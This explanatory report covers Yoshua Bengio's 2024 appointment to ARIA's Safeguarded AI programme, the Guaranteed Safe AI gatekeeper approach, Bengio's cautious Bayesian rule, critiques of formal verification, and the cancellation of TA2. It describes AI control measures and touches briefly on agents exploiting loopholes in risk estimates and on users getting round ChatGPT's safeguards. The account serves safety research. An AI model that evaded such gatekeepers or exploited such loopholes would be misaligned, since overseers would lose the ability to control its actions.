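# Yoshua Bengio's appointment as Scientific Director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024

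## The programme, the appointment and the terms of the role

On 7 August 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, announced that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would join its Safeguarded AI programme as Scientific Director. The programme had £59m to develop mathematical guarantees of safety for AI systems. Bengio was to advise David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", who ran the programme as Programme Director.

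### ARIA and its Programme Directors

Parliament legislated for ARIA in 2022, and the agency began work in January 2023. It was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency that helped to create the internet. In 2024 its sponsor was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) it started with an allocation of about £800m. It was small for its budget, with 37 staff in March 2024 and 53 a year later. The 2022 Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure.

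ARIA divides most of its research money among programmes and puts a Programme Director in charge of each. By March 2025 it had approved seven programmes worth £471m in total, of which Safeguarded AI accounted for about an eighth. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes the model as "Programme Director-led", meaning that the agency picks scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs and gives them the resources and autonomy to design and run a programme. Under ARIA's 2025 funding calls, the Programme Director also directs the selection of projects.

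This power continues after the awards are made. ARIA told Parliament in its 2024–25 report that its model relies on the freedom to cut projects and reallocate funds at short notice, and its research agreements contain a 60-day break clause that lets it end future payments. Programme Directors still answer to others. A Board oversees the whole agency, the Executive Team is responsible for the budget, and each programme needs approval before it starts. ARIA's governance chart puts the Programme Directors beside the Executive Committee, one step below the chief executive, and does not show a Scientific Director.

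### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

Dalrymple is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before joining ARIA. By ARIA's account, he had spent five years working out how mathematics might make AI trustworthy. The agency launched his programme earlier in 2024, with the £59m spread over four years. In the launch text, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), Dalrymple argued that nobody can rely on existing safety techniques alone for highly advanced systems. He wanted the kind of assurance people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme would seek this by building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses a mathematical model of the surroundings to check whether another AI's actions are safe.

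The programme was speculative, even by ARIA's own description. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, noted that very little research money had gone into quantitative safety guarantees because people considered them impossible or impractical. ARIA aimed to produce a proof of concept in a few industries where mistakes are expensive and better control would be valuable. The launch text gave the electricity grid as an example. Balancing supply and demand in Britain cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a great deal. Clinical trials and telecommunications networks were other candidates.

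In 2024 ARIA split the programme into three Technical Areas (TAs), each with its own aim and budget. TA1 was to supply the tools. Its first call, worth £3.5m, funded theoretical work on how to express models of the world, safety requirements and proofs about the output of neural networks in forms that computers can handle in practice. A later TA1 call offered £3.4m to researchers in economics, law and the social and political sciences to study questions including how a society should decide what level of risk is acceptable, and how to govern the organisations that would build or deploy safeguarded AI systems.

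TA2 was the machine-learning part, and ARIA wanted a new organisation to carry it out. TA3 covered applications, and its teams would try to show that a gatekeeper could beat current operations on both performance and reliability in a safety-critical field. ARIA set aside £5.4m for the first phase of TA3, to establish what users need, find data and set benchmarks. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, an estimated two to four groups would go on to a second phase, with much larger sums to apply the tools from the other Technical Areas.

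The three calls that ARIA had opened by the end of 2024 came to £12.3m, about a fifth of the budget. In the year to March 2025 ARIA spent only £2.3m on Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area that includes the programme. Most of the money was therefore still unallocated when Bengio joined, and good advice could have changed where it went.

### Bengio's standing in 2024

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, was already one of the best-known scientists in the field. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Today's AI systems depend on this method, which trains neural networks with many layers.

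He was also already working for the British government. After hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK commissioned him to chair a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, the report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Representatives of the countries at the summit would advise him, and the UK would supply the secretariat. This work became the International AI Safety Report. It had no formal connection with ARIA's programme, though the two are easily confused because both jobs came from British public bodies within a year of each other.

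Bengio's title at ARIA can also be confused with his post at Mila, the Montreal institute where he had been Scientific Director for years. In March 2025 he announced that he would give up the Mila post and become the institute's scientific adviser, which Mila said would leave him more time for research on AI safety and for international policy. This change applied only to Mila and is not evidence that he left ARIA.

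### What ARIA announced

The fullest text of the announcement is in ARIA's newsletter, under the title *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*. It is short, and much of it concerns Bengio's distinction and how close his research is to Dalrymple's. Two sentences describe the job. In the first, ARIA welcomes Bengio as Scientific Director "supporting the work led by" Dalrymple. In the second, it says he will work with the programme's team and with its "R&D Creators", ARIA's name for the people it funds, and will give "scientific and strategic advice" across the whole programme, concentrating on TA3 and TA2.

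Bengio could advise the funded researchers as well as ARIA's staff, and "strategic" advice presumably covers which problems the programme should take on as well as how to solve them. ARIA singled out two areas, TA3 and TA2, and put TA3 first, so descriptions of the appointment that mention only TA2 are incomplete. The omission is understandable because machine learning is Bengio's own subject, but of the two areas, only TA3 had funding on offer in August 2024.

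ARIA attached two calls for participation to the announcement. The TA3 call was a competition for funding, and ARIA encouraged applications from people working on energy systems, clinical trials, telecommunications networks or "similar mission-critical applications". No funding was on offer yet for TA2. Instead, ARIA asked for "lightweight initial Expressions of Interest" from individuals and organisations who wished to help set up a non-profit body to lead the research in that area.

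ARIA planned to give TA3 applicants their results on 18 November 2024, a little over three months after Bengio joined, so at least one round of decisions fell within his tenure. Neither the announcement nor the programme page records whether he read or commented on any of the applications.

### The title and the powers

Bengio's role as Scientific Director was advisory. Dalrymple, the Programme Director, had designed the programme and oversaw it, and he had the power to choose projects and stop them. ARIA gave Bengio no stated budget or staff, and no stated right to approve or block an award. On the published terms, his influence depended on persuading Dalrymple or the research teams. That influence could still have been considerable, because few programme managers would lightly overrule a Turing Award winner on machine learning. But such persuasion leaves little trace in public documents,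 and the title is not evidence that it happened.

One press report gave Bengio a more formal position than he had. Leonard wrote in the trade publication Computing that Bengio had "joined the board" of the project, in a news story titled *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joins UK's Safeguarded AI programme*. ARIA's announcement does not mention a board. The agency has one Board, which oversees all its programmes, and the membership lists in the annual reports for 2024–25 and 2025–26 do not include him. The governance chart does not show a separate board for Safeguarded AI. Leonard also quoted ARIA's sentence about supporting the work led by Dalrymple, and that sentence describes the position correctly.

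### Gaps in the published record

The announcement does not specify a salary or fee, a number of hours or days, or a length of term. It does not mention a contract or say whether Bengio would have a vote, or any formal part, in deciding who received money. ARIA's corporate documents do not include any of these details either.

ARIA's report for 2024–25, the financial year of the appointment, does not mention Bengio. He is not in its list of seven external advisers, which includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, or in the pages on pay and related-party transactions. The following year's report also omits him from its list of advisers. ARIA's corporate plan, *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), does mention him in a passage on attracting talent, which lists him with some venture capital funds among the people and organisations "working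 alongside our programmes". The phrase fits an outside adviser better than a member of staff, but it does not establish his legal status.

The accounts do not mention Bengio, but that does not show he was unpaid. ARIA reported only £30,600 of spending on consultancy that year, mostly for advice on metrics, so a large fee is unlikely to be included there. The agency also spent £1.5m on outside specialist support for its Programme Directors and £872,000 on developing programmes, and it did not break either figure down by person. It counted four well-paid workers outside its payroll without naming them. A payment to Bengio could fall into any of these categories, or there may have been none.

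ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists the contracts and grants above £25,000 that the agency signed between January and March 2025. Eleven are for Safeguarded AI, and none is with Bengio. The list would not include an agreement signed in August 2024 or one below the threshold. His work on the safety report is better documented. A notice on Find a Tender (2025) records a £720,000 government contract with Mila to deliver the 2025/2026 edition, with start and end dates. That sum is the price of the institute's services and does not show what Bengio himself earned.

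It is also unclear what outside interests Bengio had. ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) requires anybody who works with the agency to disclose conflicts on their first day and whenever new ones arise, and ARIA may then draw up a plan to manage them. If ARIA followed its rules, Bengio made any necessary disclosures, but the policy does not commit ARIA to publishing them. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) is public but covers only the groups in its title. It lists Dalrymple as a consultant to Survival and Flourishing and an unpaid adviser to five other organisations, including the UK's AI Safety Institute. Bengio belonged to none of the groups covered, so his absence from this register and from the January 2026 edition, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), does not show what interests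 he had.

A member of the public could try to fill such gaps at most British public bodies with a freedom-of-information request, but ARIA is exempt from that law. The Labour Party, then in opposition, tried to remove the exemption and lost. Kwasi Kwarteng, then the Business Secretary, argued that the agency's governance was robust and that members of Parliament could scrutinise its accounts. The accounts do not fill the gaps here, and ARIA has no duty under freedom-of-information law to release Bengio's contract, if he had one, or any written advice he gave. The agency does answer requests under separate rules on environmental information. In *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025), it replied to a question about its duty to protect biodiversity and enclosed its annual report. The terms of Bengio's appointment are unlikely to count as environmental information.

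## The reasons given for the appointment

ARIA said it appointed Bengio because his research fit the programme. He was then working on Cautious Scientist AI, a research agenda to find efficient ways to guarantee that an AI system would not take harmful actions. ARIA said the agenda "aligns closely" with the Safeguarded AI programme and its plan for a gatekeeper. It cited a position paper by Dalrymple, Bengio and fifteen others, which places both projects in a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI.

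Bengio's research agenda resembled Dalrymple's before the appointment. In the acknowledgements of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) trace the position paper to the Bletchley Park summit, where Dalrymple, Bengio and two of the other authors learned how similar their agendas were. A month after the summit, in the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) was already looking for guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities of competing explanations given the data. His February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, started from the danger of a superintelligent system that is confidently wrong about the harm its actions could do.

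ARIA therefore had good grounds for its claim. Comparing the two men's methods is a better test of that claim than the position paper, which is not independent evidence because Dalrymple was one of its two lead authors and Bengio a core author.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the gatekeeper

Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce this guarantee. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The *safety specification* states precisely what must not happen, or the highest probability allowed for it. Ideally, a society would decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. The *verifier* is the procedure that shows the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

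Without a world model, a verifier could check only the AI system's outputs, for instance that a controller never sends two conflicting commands. To prove that a command won't injure anybody, the verifier also needs a model of the surroundings to predict what happens afterwards, and a specification that defines "injure" in that model's terms.

The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system will always meet the specification. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as a proof that the risk is at most 1%. The weakest of the three is an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation runs longer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are various kinds of testing, levels 6 and 7 are estimates that are reliable only in the limit, and levels 9 and 10 are sound bounds and proofs. They say a strong guarantee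 needs level 8 or above, where the verifier at least shows how much it has left unchecked.

A gatekeeper uses these components to check each action or plan that a powerful AI system proposes. It works out from the world model what could follow, checks the result against the specification, and lets the proposal through only if it passes. Nobody needs to understand the system's inner workings for this, because the guarantee concerns its output.

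The checks continue after approval. In the position paper's example of a self-driving car, the specification is a rulebook, and the world model covers other road users, the road and the weather. Monitors in the car check whether real conditions still match the model's assumptions. If they do not, a backup system takes over, since simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

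Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper and succeeded Dalrymple as Programme Director in 2026, describes, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a way to lighten the verifier's task. The verifier has to show only that, over the next couple of steps, a simpler and more conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that an advanced controller will be safe indefinitely. If the next steps would take the system to a point where the simpler controller could no longer do so, that controller takes over first.

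### Bengio's cautious rule

In the month of the appointment, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) published Bengio's version of a verifier in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They ask how a system can limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote will fail if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate.

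In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the system gives each one a weight. This is its posterior probability, which combines how plausible the theory was at the outset with how well it accounts for the data. The system ranks the theories by weight and works down the list. It keeps a theory if

weight of the theory ≥ α × (combined weight of that theory and all those above it),

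where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The system then finds the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

In an invented example, an AI system that helps run an electricity grid proposes taking a power line out of service, and the operator accepts up to a 5% probability of harm. Three theories describe the state of the grid.

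| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound grid | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| Worn equipment | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.082 |
| Hidden fault | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 | 0.02 ÷ 1.00 = 0.02 |

The weighted average of the three probabilities is 1.45%, so a system that relied on the average would allow the action. With α at 0.01, the cautious rule keeps all three theories, so the worst probability is 60% and the rule blocks the action. With α at 0.05, the rule drops the hidden-fault theory. The worst remaining probability is 2%, and the rule allows the action.

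The choice of α therefore decides the outcome, and the paper's main theorem ties it to a level of confidence. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's weight before any data arrived, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true theory, and the true risk never exceeds the worst probability among the theories kept. If the three theories of the grid each started with a weight of one third, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017, so the rule keeps the hidden-fault theory and blocks the action. For 90% confidence, the operator could set α at 0.03, and the action would go ahead with the same data and the same 5% limit.

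Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations from an unchanging source. It picks the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the example this is the hidden-fault theory, so the simpler rule also blocks the action. Its guarantee holds only after enough data, and the theorem gives no figure for how much.

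The 2025 revision of the paper includes a small experiment. In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. If a reward went above a threshold, an "explosion" killed the agent and ended the episode. With a very low α, the cautious rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the rule rarely intervened and the agent often died. In between, the cautious rule did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The experiment shows the trade-off between reward and safety, but it is not evidence that the cautious rule works better in practice than an average with a strict limit.

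### Where proofs and probabilities differ

Bengio and colleagues use the three components from the position paper: their weighted theories are the world model, a yes-or-no variable for harm is the specification, and the comparison with the limit is the verifier. Both approaches can also prepare for the worst case. Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list possible human behaviours and the verifier should check the specification against every one. The cautious rule does much the same with theories.

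A formal proof can cover a whole system for every input, whereas the cautious rule judges each action in the situation at hand, because the number of possible inputs is astronomical and a single case is easier to assess. Under the cautious rule, the developer does not have to write down a definition of harm in advance. The system could learn a definition from data or from instructions in ordinary language, and treat any ambiguity as further uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications in ordinary language low if a black-box AI system has to interpret them.

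The larger difference is how far people can check the result. A proof may be very hard to find, but according to the position paper, a program of a few hundred lines can confirm that it is correct. The weights in the cautious rule can't be checked so easily. Calculating them exactly is usually impossible, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate. Their theorem gives a sound bound if the weights are exact. A system with estimated weights would probably rank at level 6 or 7 on the position paper's scale, below what Dalrymple and colleagues require for a strong guarantee.

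Dalrymple's plan nevertheless needed something like Bengio's work. He and his co-authors doubted that people could write accurate world models by hand for systems as complex as an economy or an ecosystem, and they discussed Bengio's method as a way to learn such models from data. This need is a better argument for the appointment than the similarity between the two agendas, although ARIA did not explain the appointment in those terms.

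### What Bengio told MIT Technology Review

Melissa Heikkilä interviewed Bengio and Dalrymple for MIT Technology Review in August 2024, and ARIA linked to the interview from its announcement. Bengio gave reasons there that went beyond scientific fit, including that companies have no mathematical guarantee that their AI systems will behave as intended. The position paper likewise objects that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of release.

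Bengio also argued that AI systems are becoming so complex that only other AI systems can check them. Those other systems would then need to be checked too. A simple program can confirm a formal proof, even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. How to check Bengio's own method was still an open question in 2024, because the neural network that estimates the risk is itself a complex AI system.

He also took the role because he thought the programme would widen cooperation between countries on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries ratified several nuclear treaties partly because each could verify what the others were doing. They say a safety proof that every party can audit might allow similar agreements on AI between governments that do not trust one another.

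### The objection from imperfect world models

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that a guarantee is only as good as its model of the world. Dickson (2024) argued this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong about two weeks after ARIA's announcement. Proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

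Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require a physical simulation of a whole human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

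Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own margin of error. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε were 0.1%, for example, that minimum would be about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. This is a reason to use short guarantees that the operator renews often, as the position paper also suggests. Dickson expected that guarantees could cover short periods at most, while Ammann considers such periods useful enough.

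Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann adds that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature never reaches 50. Similarly, a verifier could rule out dangerous viruses without simulating a whole body, by rejecting every sequence whose proteins might let the virus enter a human cell. Ammann concedes that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Bengio's cautious rule can likewise stop harmless actions along with dangerous ones.

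One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor is meant to detect when it isn't. The doubt about feasibility is harder to dismiss, and a worked example would answer it better than another argument.

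Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the position paper, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up, but it does not settle the dispute, because Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs and doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications. Another commenter pointed out that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it will never harm something else, for instance by triggering an unknown bug in a distant database.

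The two sides disagree less about the uses ARIA chose. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but does not think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving the software that runs power plants. The objection is much stronger against the wider hope of containing a very powerful AI system in an open environment.

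Bengio's rule has this weakness too, because the theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. If none of the three theories described the real problem with the grid, the worst of their probabilities might be far too low.

Dickson also doubts the international argument, because even a correct proof does not show that the machine being inspected is the one the proof describes. Governments would therefore still need intrusive physical inspections. Ammann would address this by combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. That might work, but any treaty would then depend on trusted hardware as well as mathematics.

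### From Cautious Scientist AI to Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio's agenda got a shorter name, Scientist AI, and a more ambitious aim. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his team proposed it as a foundation for safe superintelligence. The system would be "non-agentic", meaning that it would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year, according to Goldman's Fortune article *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026). He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that AI would be safe if developers could make it honest, and that they could do so by changing how they train it.

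LawZero, the laboratory Bengio had founded, and its collaborators made the technical case in mid-2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate "this person claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. A guardrail estimates how much each answer would raise the risk of harm compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

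The 2024 paper dealt with dangerous actions by an AI agent, and the 2026 paper deals with the possibility that the predictor doing the checking is itself dangerous. Its main theorem states that the probability of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar scores in training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To take invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors argue that both quantities should be small, but they do not measure either for a real system. They also specify what the labelling of the training data must achieve, but do not give an algorithm for it.

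The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. It also leaves open whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers, so the objection from imperfect world models still applies. The new guardrail is less cautious than the 2024 rule in one respect, because it starts from the predictor's overall probability of harm. In the grid example, that would be the 1.45% average rather than the 60% worst case. The guardrail also relies on safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is high.

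## What happened to the part of the programme he was to guide

TA2, the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, was the closest to Bengio's own research. ARIA began looking for people to run it the month he joined, and opened a two-step competition for the work in April 2025. Later that year ARIA stopped the competition without awarding the £18m main grant.

### The search for founders

In August 2024, ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* invited people to help set up a British non-profit to carry out all of TA2. The non-profit could be started from scratch or created as an affiliate of an existing organisation, such as an AI laboratory or an infrastructure company. ARIA promised it support from the programme team, "in particular" Dalrymple and Bengio.

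ARIA intended to open Phase 1 before the end of 2024 but did not do so until April 2025. By March 2025 it had revised the request. The new version, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, put the grant at £18m and again named Bengio as support. It also loosened two conditions, changing "non-profit organisation" to "organisation" and the board's "sole mission" of serving humanity to its "key mission". The April call restored both stricter conditions. ARIA did not explain either change.

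### The four research objectives

The plan for TA2 was to keep a very capable AI model inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, each with a mathematical guarantee for a particular use. Only the narrower systems would be deployed. In its April 2025 call, ARIA divided the research into four objectives.

The first was world-modelling. AI assistants would help engineers turn their knowledge of the grid into a world model that people could audit.

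The second was coherent reasoning, meaning ways to draw correct conclusions from that model. Exact calculation may take far too long, so ARIA suggested two shortcuts. One was amortised inference, which trains a neural network on many probability calculations so that it can quickly approximate the answer to a new one. The other was to use a neural network to guide an exact search algorithm towards the most promising places to look. Poor guidance would slow the search, but the answer would still be correct.

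The third objective was safety verification, which would use the model to check a proposed action, such as taking a power line out of service. The evidence could be a formal proof or a probability from amortised inference. The system would reject any action whose estimated risk exceeded a set threshold.

The fourth was policy training, which would produce the controller. The controller had to perform well and carry a safety guarantee for a limited period. A backup controller would take over whenever verification failed.

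ARIA wanted TA2 to show that AI systems with such guarantees could compete economically with ordinary ones. Applicants therefore had to propose a measure of progress for each objective, say how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI and "assuming no slowdown". ARIA was thus already asking how much a dedicated team would add to what AI companies were going to achieve anyway, the same question over which it later cancelled TA2.

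The rest of the programme depended on the new organisation too. The organisation was to approve the requirements for the TA1 teams' software in May 2026 and take over maintaining their code in late summer 2027.

### The money and the governance demands

ARIA ran the competition in two phases so that more teams could prepare a serious proposal before it committed the large grant.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
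|---|---|---|
| Funding | £1m in total | £18m |
| Number of awards | Up to five | One |
| Applications opened | 2 April 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
| Deadline | 30 April 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Planned decision | 30 May 2025 | November to December 2025 |
| Period of work | 3.5 months | Start of 2026 to end of 2027 |
| Length of proposal | 4 pages | 30–50 pages |

A Phase 1 grant paid for the equivalent of one or two full-time people. Five equal grants would have been worth £200,000 each. Teams without a Phase 1 grant could still enter Phase 2. Phase 2 applicants had to show that, if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6m, a fifth of ARIA's grant. ARIA also warned in the April call that it might fund nobody.

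In the Phase 2 call, ARIA gave applicants more space for governance than for research, with up to 40 pages for nine organisational questions and up to 10 for five technical ones. Applicants had to choose a legal form and explain how they would make the organisation's non-profit status as hard as possible to reverse. They also had to say how board members would be chosen and replaced, and how they would prevent a spin-off or restructuring from separating the inventions from the original mission. Most of the work had to take place in the UK.

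ARIA made these demands because of the risk of misuse. A technique that makes an AI system reliably meet any specification will also work for a harmful one. In its programme thesis, which sets out the case for the programme, ARIA acknowledged that successful TA2 work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. It therefore wanted the work kept secret by default, with a board deciding what to release. It ruled out for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security.

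In June 2025 ARIA reported that it had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1, but did not name them. In an archive entry on its *Funded projects* page, online in June 2026, ARIA says only that Phase 1 funded up to five teams, though the same page lists the titles and leaders of 22 theory projects in TA1. Without the names of the TA2 teams, outsiders cannot ask them what advice they received from Bengio.

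### Bengio's duties in the competition

The April 2025 call is more specific about Bengio's work than the announcement of his appointment was. Each Phase 1 team could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with him and Dalrymple to discuss its thinking. Teams that missed the Phase 1 deadline could send a shorter proposal until 17 August 2025. They could not win a grant, but if ARIA liked their proposal, they could discuss their ideas with the programme team, "including the Scientific Director".

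The meetings were optional for the teams, and ARIA's documents on the competition do not record how many took place. Bengio, Dalrymple and Ammann took part in a recorded conversation about the vision for TA2, with Adam Marblestone as an outside moderator. The call links to the recording, so applicants could hear from Bengio before they wrote their proposals.

None of this gave him a part in choosing the winners. The Programme Director was in charge of selection in Phase 1, helped by expert reviewers from inside and outside ARIA. Bengio could have been one of those reviewers, but the call does not name them or list reviewing among his tasks. For Phase 2, ARIA planned to use a similar mix of evaluators and then hold technical interviews with a shortlist.

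### Traces of his ideas in the research plan

Two features of the April 2025 call, amortised inference and the rejection of any plan whose risk exceeds a threshold, resemble parts of Bengio's cautious rule. If these features had first appeared in 2025, they would be fair evidence of his influence as Scientific Director.

ARIA published the first version of its thesis in February 2024 and a revised version, 1.1, dated August 2024. The revised thesis already recommends amortised inference for both reasoning and verification, in wording that the 2025 call partly repeats. It also cites several works that Bengio wrote or co-wrote, including one on neural networks for scientific discovery.

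Version 1.1 also lists the changes since February. ARIA had added an objective for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities from a world model. In February it had required sound bounds on risk as evidence, but it now also accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided the method includes adversarial training, in which a system searches for the worst case. On the position paper's scale of verifiers, this lowered the minimum to level 7, one level below what Dalrymple, Bengio and their co-authors require for a strong guarantee.

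This change brought the programme closer to Bengio's approach and came either in the six months before he joined or within weeks of his arrival. ARIA attributed it to public feedback and discussions with experts, whom it did not name. Bengio is an obvious candidate, because he and Dalrymple had published the position paper together in May 2024 and the revised thesis uses that paper's scale. If he did influence the change, it was probably through his work with Dalrymple before the appointment.

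The threshold rule is weaker evidence. The August 2024 request does not include it, and the 2025 call states it more directly than version 1.1 does. But the revised thesis already proposed using AI systems only if the probability of unsafe behaviour stayed below a set percentage. It also discussed "probabilistic shielding", which stops a controller from considering actions that a verifier would reject, and cited a 2018 paper on the method. Many people in the field could have written such a rule. The call does not mention the most distinctive part of Bengio's version, which is its use of the worst estimate among the plausible theories.

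One smaller change after August 2024 does fit Bengio's work. In the 2025 call, ARIA lists amortised inference with guarantees that hold only in the limit as a possible verification method, and omits the condition about adversarial training. That would admit an approach like his more easily. But the call refers readers to the thesis for details, so ARIA may have shortened the text without meaning to relax the requirement.

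### How ARIA stopped the competition

ARIA explained the cancellation on 28 November 2025 in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop would "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team would add much less than he had thought when the programme began.

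By Dalrymple's account, he told Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team for Phase 2. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says he had not realised that this was possible, and he quickly agreed. The three then called ARIA's chief executive, who approved.

Dalrymple did not say when the decision was made, but he said that it had not occurred to him to abandon the process "so close to applications closing", and the deadline was 1 October 2025. The decision was therefore probably made in September or soon afterwards, and certainly between the opening of Phase 2 on 25 June and the interview on 28 November. It is unclear whether any team had already submitted its proposal of up to 50 pages.

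His argument is strongest for the parts of TA2 that involve writing models and finding proofs. He said AI companies wanted difficult tasks for training their next models, and a program that checks proofs gives feedback that is hard to cheat. He did not say whether he expected the companies to produce reliable estimates of risk, the part of TA2 closest to Bengio's research. He also did not discuss governance. TA2 was supposed to create a British non-profit with unusually strict safeguards, which better models from AI companies would not provide.

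In the interview, Dalrymple names the people who made the decision and does not mention Bengio. ARIA had asked Bengio to concentrate on TA2 and TA3, so it would have been natural to consult him before cancelling one of them. Somebody may have done so without it coming up in the interview, which is short and describes only the final conversations.

### The programme after TA2

ARIA moved the £18m to TA1, the programme's work on tools. It had designed the tools for controlling physical systems such as power grids, and now wanted them to verify software and computer hardware as well. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness, to protect the internet connections of water systems, power grids and air traffic control.

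ARIA next changed TA3, the other area Bengio was to concentrate on. In an update in early 2026, it dropped the planned second phase, in which the most promising teams would have built working products for industry. First-phase projects could run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA does not mention advice from Bengio in its description of the project.

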